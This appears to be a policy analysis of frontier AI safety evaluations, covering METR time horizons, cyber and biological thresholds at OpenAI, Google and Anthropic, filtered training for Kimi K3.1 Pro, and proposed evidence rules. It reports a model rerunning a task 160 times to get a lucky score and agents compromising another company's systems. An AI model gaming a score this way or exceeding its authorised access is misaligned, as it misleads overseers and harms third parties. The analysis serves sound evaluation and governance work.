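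Long tasks are a particular problem because there have been so few of them. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a model's horizon can rise considerably if the model solves some of the tasks longer than eight hours through luck or overfitting. METR's older test suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so two lucky successes would have raised the success rate on them by 14 percentage points. METR (2026) increased the number to 31 in January, in a suite of 228 tasks, so the same two successes would now add about 6 points.

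Adding tasks reduces the influence of luck and of any one leaked solution, but it does much less to reduce the influence of practice on long programming jobs in general. Checking for the effect of such practice requires a control test with a different type of work.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20 and covered public models' performance on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones did. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

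Two of the new tasks depended on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks avoid the main weakness of the earlier suite, since a developer can't easily automate rewards for designing a useful evaluation. As control tests, though, they have the same flaw as the detective puzzles in the Olmo 3 study. If no model produces a useful evaluation, the result can't show whether newer models are closer to doing so than older ones. Scoring arguments is more informative because models can do it with varying success, and repeating it with several generations of models would show whether judgment is also improving, but more slowly.

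Agreement between the ECI and the time horizon also doesn't rule out an effect of training. Both measures show that progress sped up in 2024, but *General capability* points out that developers' choices influence benchmarks as well as models, so the agreement may come from a shared measurement artefact. Reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics could raise both measures even if nothing else improved.

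*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) checks benchmark results against company data by comparing time horizons estimated from ECI scores with the length of tasks that models complete in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

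The size of the gap alone is weak evidence of task-specific training, because real work is messier than a test and staff may choose to hand over unusual tasks. The slower growth is better evidence, since constant messiness would affect the level of performance more than its growth. But four months is a short period, and staff may have delegated different kinds of tasks as the agents improved.

### Whether checkable skills are enough

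One explanation for Anthropic's index that fits the evidence so far is that models have improved mainly at work a computer can grade, because such work gives reinforcement learning a reliable signal. Epoch AI found acceleration on indices dominated by mathematics and programming but none on WeirdML, and METR found a similar divide between coding and judgment. If so, an index built from gradable tasks would rise quickly while models improved slowly at the hardest parts of research, such as choosing a direction or recognizing that a result is wrong. Mythos Preview's 160 reruns in search of a lucky measurement are a small example of a model showing skill at raising a score but not judgment about the score's purpose.

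On the other account, AI could double the pace without inventing anything. A researcher may spend most of the day writing code, running experiments and fixing errors, and this work is largely checkable. Brinsa reports that one researcher METR interviewed said staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take two days, and that with AI's help they now try far more. If testing an idea becomes quick enough, a researcher can also rely less on judgment, trying twenty ideas and keeping the one that works.

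This account has to explain a large speed-up, as Cotra's calculation shows. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year. If computing power keeps growing at that rate, algorithms must improve 27-fold in a year to reach the 81-fold increase (3 × 27 = 81). That is three years of progress at the original rate (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast. Cotra allows for a speed-up of two to three times.

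Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and more of their labour can't fully replace it. Cotra assumes a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute).

With compute unchanged, tripling the pace of progress requires 3² = 9 times as much effective labour, and doubling it requires 4 times as much. Discoveries also become harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra estimates that after several months at the faster pace, the necessary speed-up would be perhaps 10 times, with wide uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. This is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

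A tenfold speed-up leaves little room for work that AI can't accelerate. If AI speeds up a share p of a researcher's work by a factor of s, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. If p is 50%, the result can never exceed 2, even when the checkable half takes no time at all. If p is 90%, a twelvefold speed-up of that part makes the whole job 5.7 times as fast, and the limit is 10. So on Cotra's estimate, narrow skills could double AI progress only if they covered nearly all of researchers' work, or if cheap experiments had greatly reduced the need for the rest. That is a stronger requirement than the anecdotes about faster coding establish, though a lower estimate of the necessary labour would relax it. With a requirement of 4 times, AI would have to cover at least 75%.

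Under both accounts, models are best at checkable work. The accounts differ mainly over how much of AI research is checkable. METR's doubling may therefore be real in the sense relevant to Anthropic's threshold, even if the same models remain poor at judgment. More benchmark scores would not show which account is right, because both predict that scores will keep rising. Direct estimates of algorithmic progress, such as how much less computing power Anthropic now needs to train a model of a given quality, would be much better evidence. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress during its eleven weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted them along with other evidence.

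## Cyber and biological thresholds in frontier safety policies

Anthropic's research threshold depends on how fast AI is improving. Cyber and biological thresholds concern what someone could do with a model, so one trained skill can matter as much as general ability. A model that could only break into web browsers would score low on the Epoch Capabilities Index but would still be dangerous.

### What each threshold names

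OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists two skills, either of which puts a model at Critical. One is finding and exploiting zero-days (flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. The other is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

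The biological thresholds are mostly defined by what a model enables people to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the second of its three tiers at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is compared with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the third tier if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also reaches that tier if it has the skill to complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat by itself with laboratory equipment.

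OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on cyberattacks. The Preparedness Framework's High level, which ailabwatch quotes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes a model that can automate attacks, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, in a way that removes bottlenecks. The governance framework's second tier uses nearly the same words but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which makes it partly a claim about attackers as well as the model's skill.

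Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, defines both thresholds by a model's effects. A model reaches the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threshold if its help to actors with low to medium resources would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The cyber threshold applies the same standard to help with high-impact attacks. Expected harm depends on how many attackers there are and how good the defences are, so a model could cross a threshold without changing. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also listed a Google threshold for cyber autonomy, which is closer to a skill. The April 2026 version of the framework has only one cyber threshold, for uplift (help to attackers).

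Anthropic's safety policy has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and help with new ones. The 2024 version set the lower threshold at significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview assesses four risks under the policy, and cyberattacks are not among them. Anthropic withheld the model from general release largely because of its cyber abilities, but says the policy did not require this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the policy changes, but no threshold for cyberattacks.

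| Threshold | What it names | What can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber (Critical) | Skill | Tests and expert assessment, or being unable to rule it out |
| OpenAI, biology (second tier) | Help to novices | The same |
| Google, cyber and biology | Additional expected harm | Early-warning tests, followed by expert analysis |
| Anthropic, biology | Help to people making weapons | Expert testing, trials with people and automated tests, considered together |
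| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold found in the policy's risk assessments | – |

Benchmark scores serve as early signs that a model may be close to one of these thresholds, but none of the thresholds is itself a score. OpenAI sets performance levels in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, and then looks at other evidence. It has also treated models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out.

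Google calls its warning levels alert thresholds. The Future of Life Institute describes a Google model that crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift but not the critical level. The uplift tests used eight challenges covering four skills, including reconnaissance and tool development, so each challenge accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the success rate. If Google judges that a model's abilities are still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold. Changing it is reasonable when narrow training has raised the score, but a developer could also keep raising the threshold whenever a model crosses it.

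### Evaluation duties in the EU and California

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do. Their evaluations need internal validity, meaning that the results don't come from faults in the method, such as contamination. They also need external validity, meaning that the results hold outside the test, which is threatened when a gain doesn't transfer. Evaluators must also try to draw out a model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could.

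California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, focuses on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't specify how good the evaluations have to be, so a developer could comply by accurately describing a weak test.

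Neither set of duties includes a pass mark on any benchmark. Under OpenAI's governance framework, written to meet both, a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses counts as severe harm, which no benchmark measures directly. The framework also commits OpenAI to updating its risk report for the EU if further training materially changes a model's capabilities, which would cover narrow training of a dangerous skill.

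### When a narrow skill is enough

A threshold defined by a skill applies whether a model's gain came from task-specific training or from general ability. A model that can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended systems meets OpenAI's definition, even if it learned to do so from a hundred thousand similar exercises and improved at nothing else.

Transfer matters when a test is used to estimate a wider danger. Suppose a biological procedure has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one, independently of the others, so the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If a model's advice raises the chance of success on one step to 90%, the score on a test of that step rises by 40 points, but the chance of completing the procedure rises only to 5.6%. Training a model on questions about that step could therefore raise its benchmark score substantially while increasing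 the danger only slightly.

A benchmark score may also understate a model's potential if its training left out the relevant material but it could learn the skill quickly. An ordinary evaluation would miss this because it measures only current performance. If attackers can obtain the weights, a threshold intended to prevent misuse should depend on what the model could do after as much further training as they can afford.

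Developers are especially likely to train cyber skills directly. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that AI development rewards skills that are easy to check, and that models can work directly with code and networks. On a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version specialized for programming, scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). These scores don't show whether the newer model improved as much at attacking a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

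### Real software after Cybench

Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave it. Cybench is a public set of capture-the-flag problems. Like Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, this perfect score is only a lower limit on ability and may be partly due to contamination. Anthropic then used real software for a harder test.

In one evaluation, models had to turn flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser into working attacks. Most successful attacks used the same few flaws, so Anthropic ran the evaluation again without the two most used. A real attacker would also choose the easiest flaw, so doing so is not a weakness. But a high success rate that depends on two flaws is poor evidence that the model could attack a browser with those flaws fixed.

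Suppose two models both succeed in 80% of attempts, but when the two flaws they exploit most often are removed, one falls to 5% and the other to 60%. Both are dangerous to anyone running the unpatched browser, but only the second has shown a skill that extends to many flaws. Its result is therefore better evidence of meeting a threshold like OpenAI's, which requires exploits of all severity levels in many systems, though both models were tested on only one browser.

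Evidence from other targets helps fill that gap. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and browsers without human help. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra found and used two zero-days while working through the 20 newer V8 vulnerabilities. In separate expert-led tests, Astra also escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it. The models could not have memorized flaws that nobody had reported, and a working attack on widely used software is close to the harm the threshold is meant to prevent.

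### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to make a model less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

The filtered model therefore kept 48 of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. If the test's items are equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1, the three scores correspond to abilities of 2.25, 1.45 and −0.71 on the logistic scale, relative to the items' difficulty. The filtered model then keeps 2.16 of the 2.96 units of improvement, or about 73%.

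The remaining improvement could come from general programming and reasoning skills that also help with hacking, from attack material that the filter missed, or from ordinary security material that teaches much the same thing. The scores can't show which explanation is right, but all three suggest that filtering obvious attack material removes only a small part of the ability.

How easily someone could restore the rest matters more, because Moonshot released the weights in November. The 90.5% result shows that a model of this kind can reach that level with the right training data. A buyer of attack tools could collect such data and fine-tune the public model, though the cost is unknown. Fine-tuning might recover less than including the material from the start, or more if the attacker chose examples specifically for the task. For a risk assessment, 90.5% is therefore a more cautious figure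 than 81%, though it isn't an upper limit.

If Moonshot had kept the weights private and prevented users from fine-tuning the model, the released score would be a better guide to its risk. The filter would then probably have reduced what most attackers could do, although the weights could still be stolen. The same 9.5-point reduction can therefore lower risk much more for a closed model than for an open one.

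An open release can also affect how other companies apply their thresholds. Google's framework considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, because a new model then adds less risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful release can weaken the case for safeguards everywhere.

### Biology benchmarks and laboratory work

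A biology test is much further from the dangerous act than an exploit test is. Making a biological weapon would require physical work that a language model cannot do by itself, such as keeping cells alive and noticing contamination. A good answer to a written question may not help a novice who can't recognize what has gone wrong.

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. On their own, these scores suggest that a model might greatly help beginners.

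*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled the steps needed to produce a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and assessors didn't know each participant's group.

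Of the participants with language models, 5.2% completed the main workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The language-model group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group (p = 0.059). When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

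The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models but much weaker evidence against a moderate one, because only about four people in one group and five in the other completed the workflow. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with language models to 6 points better. A gain of 6 points would nearly double the internet group's success rate.

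Small gains on separate steps can also compound. If a model made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success on all three would be 2.7 times as likely (1.4³). The completion rates in the trial show no sign of this, and the interval for a single step includes no effect. But a trial that measured only completion could miss the early stages of such a gain, and participants with language models seemed to get further through the intermediate steps.

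The result may also be out of date, because current models are much more capable than those of mid-2025 and people have had more practice using them. A new trial might find a large effect. The old trial still shows that a model can outperform experts on written laboratory questions without greatly improving how novices perform in the lab.

In July 2025, while the trial was under way, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High for biological risk. If the trial's result applied to that product, the classification may have been a false alarm, but that wouldn't make it a bad decision, because OpenAI had to decide before the result was known.

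### False alarms and missed dangers

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of missing the danger, and F the cost of unnecessary safeguards. Acting is better on average when

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M).

If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%. If it is only 10 times as bad, the cutoff is 1/11, or about 9%.

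Now suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous. A benchmark raises an alarm for 90% of the dangerous models. It also raises one for 30% of the harmless models, because narrow training inflates their scores. After an alarm, the developer runs a control test, on which scores stay flat for 80% of harmless models and 20% of dangerous ones, regardless of their benchmark results. The last row shows a worse benchmark, which detects only half of the dangerous models because evaluators didn't fine-tune the models first.

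| Result | Probability of danger | If M is 50 times F | If M is 10 times F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 14% | Act | Act |
| Alarm, but control score is flat | 4% | Act | Don't act |
| No alarm | 0.7% | Don't act | Don't act |
| No alarm from the worse benchmark | 3.6% | Act | Don't act |

When a missed danger would be catastrophic, evidence that a benchmark gain is narrow may not be enough to justify relaxing precautions. A benchmark that misses dangerous models is also a more serious problem than one that raises too many alarms, because even its reassuring results leave too much risk. When the harm from a missed danger is closer to the harm from a false alarm, the control test changes the decision.

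The harm from missing a real danger, relative to the harm from a false alarm, probably differs between the two fields. An engineered pathogen could spread beyond anyone's control, while unnecessary restrictions on dangerous biology affect a fairly small group of researchers. Cyber restrictions affect many more people, including those who defend systems against attack. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, so it gives vetted security professionals wider access. OpenAI likewise acknowledged that limiting Astra would prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A false alarm can make attacks more successful if defenders lose access to a model and attackers have something nearly as good.

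Safeguards during development also use computing power and delay training. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It was responding partly to the crossing of a threshold and partly to an incident in which its agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

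The calculation leaves out a further harm from repeated false alarms. If every new model sets off the same alarm, staff may stop taking it seriously, or managers may raise the level that triggers it. Better evidence about narrow gains helps keep alarms credible, even when one flat control score shouldn't change the decision.

### What a policy could require

A policy that took task-specific training seriously could ask developers for five kinds of evidence:

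1. A statement of training overlap. The developer would describe how closely its training tasks resembled each dangerous-capability test and whether staff used the test's scores to choose training data. Neither OpenAI's governance framework nor Google's framework contains a commitment to disclose this.
2. A control test of the same danger in a different form. If the main test used browsers, the control might use operating systems. The model should score well above zero and well below the maximum.
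3. Fresh items, such as vulnerabilities that became public after training ended.
4. A fine-tuned upper estimate. Evaluators would train a copy of the model on the dangerous task with about as much effort as a capable attacker could afford, and report its score beside that of the released version. This borrows from train-before-test, but its purpose is to estimate the worst case for one model rather than to compare several fairly.
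5. An outcome measure, such as working attacks on current, well-defended software or a laboratory trial with novices.

Different thresholds need different parts of this list. Fresh items and an outcome measure are enough to show that a model has a particular cyber skill, even if the control score is flat. For a threshold based on help to novices, the outcome measure matters most because written tests can differ so much from laboratory work. The fine-tuned estimate matters most for models whose weights are public or might be stolen.

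Developers have already accepted some of the reasoning behind the fourth item. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound. Google notes in its framework that other people may put far more effort into elicitation than the company does when assessing risk. An estimate from a fine-tuned model would show how much difference that extra effort could make, although it would also be a lower bound, since an attacker might find a better method.

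Cost is the most obvious objection. Expert attacks on hardened software require scarce specialists, and the laboratory trial needed 153 participants over a summer. Repeating such a trial for every model would be unreasonable. Developers could instead share the cost of occasional trials and use the results to learn which cheaper tests predict how much a model helps people in practice. Government testers could run some of these trials. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has studied more than 30 leading systems, including their cyber, chemical and biological abilities.

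Concerns about secrecy are a stronger reason to withhold the evidence than to avoid collecting it. Details of training data could help competitors, and details of a biological test could help an attacker. Google's framework already allows concerns about proprietary and sensitive information to limit its disclosures to governments. But an independent reviewer could examine the training overlap in private and publish only a broad rating for each test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation (drawing out a model's abilities) and independent external testing, so a report of this kind could easily include such a rating. The fine-tuned copy is a harder problem because it would be more dangerous than the original. Evaluators would have to isolate it and delete it afterwards, and for some biological tasks they might reasonably decide that creating it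 was not worth the risk.

The rules must allow developers to act quickly. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It confirmed the finding 25 days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that it released the model two days after that. Requiring all five kinds of evidence before acting would have delayed the safeguards when they were most needed.

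Developers should therefore need this evidence to relax safeguards, not to introduce them. A high score, even on a flawed benchmark, would be enough to trigger temporary safeguards. To remove them, the developer would have to show that the gain was narrow, that the skill was harmless, and that affordable fine-tuning would not make the model dangerous. Developers could still object that competitors with weaker rules would release first, and Google says that its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field adopts them. A shared legal standard would address this problem better than five separate company policies, but it would have to cover developers that publish their weights as well as those that sell access.
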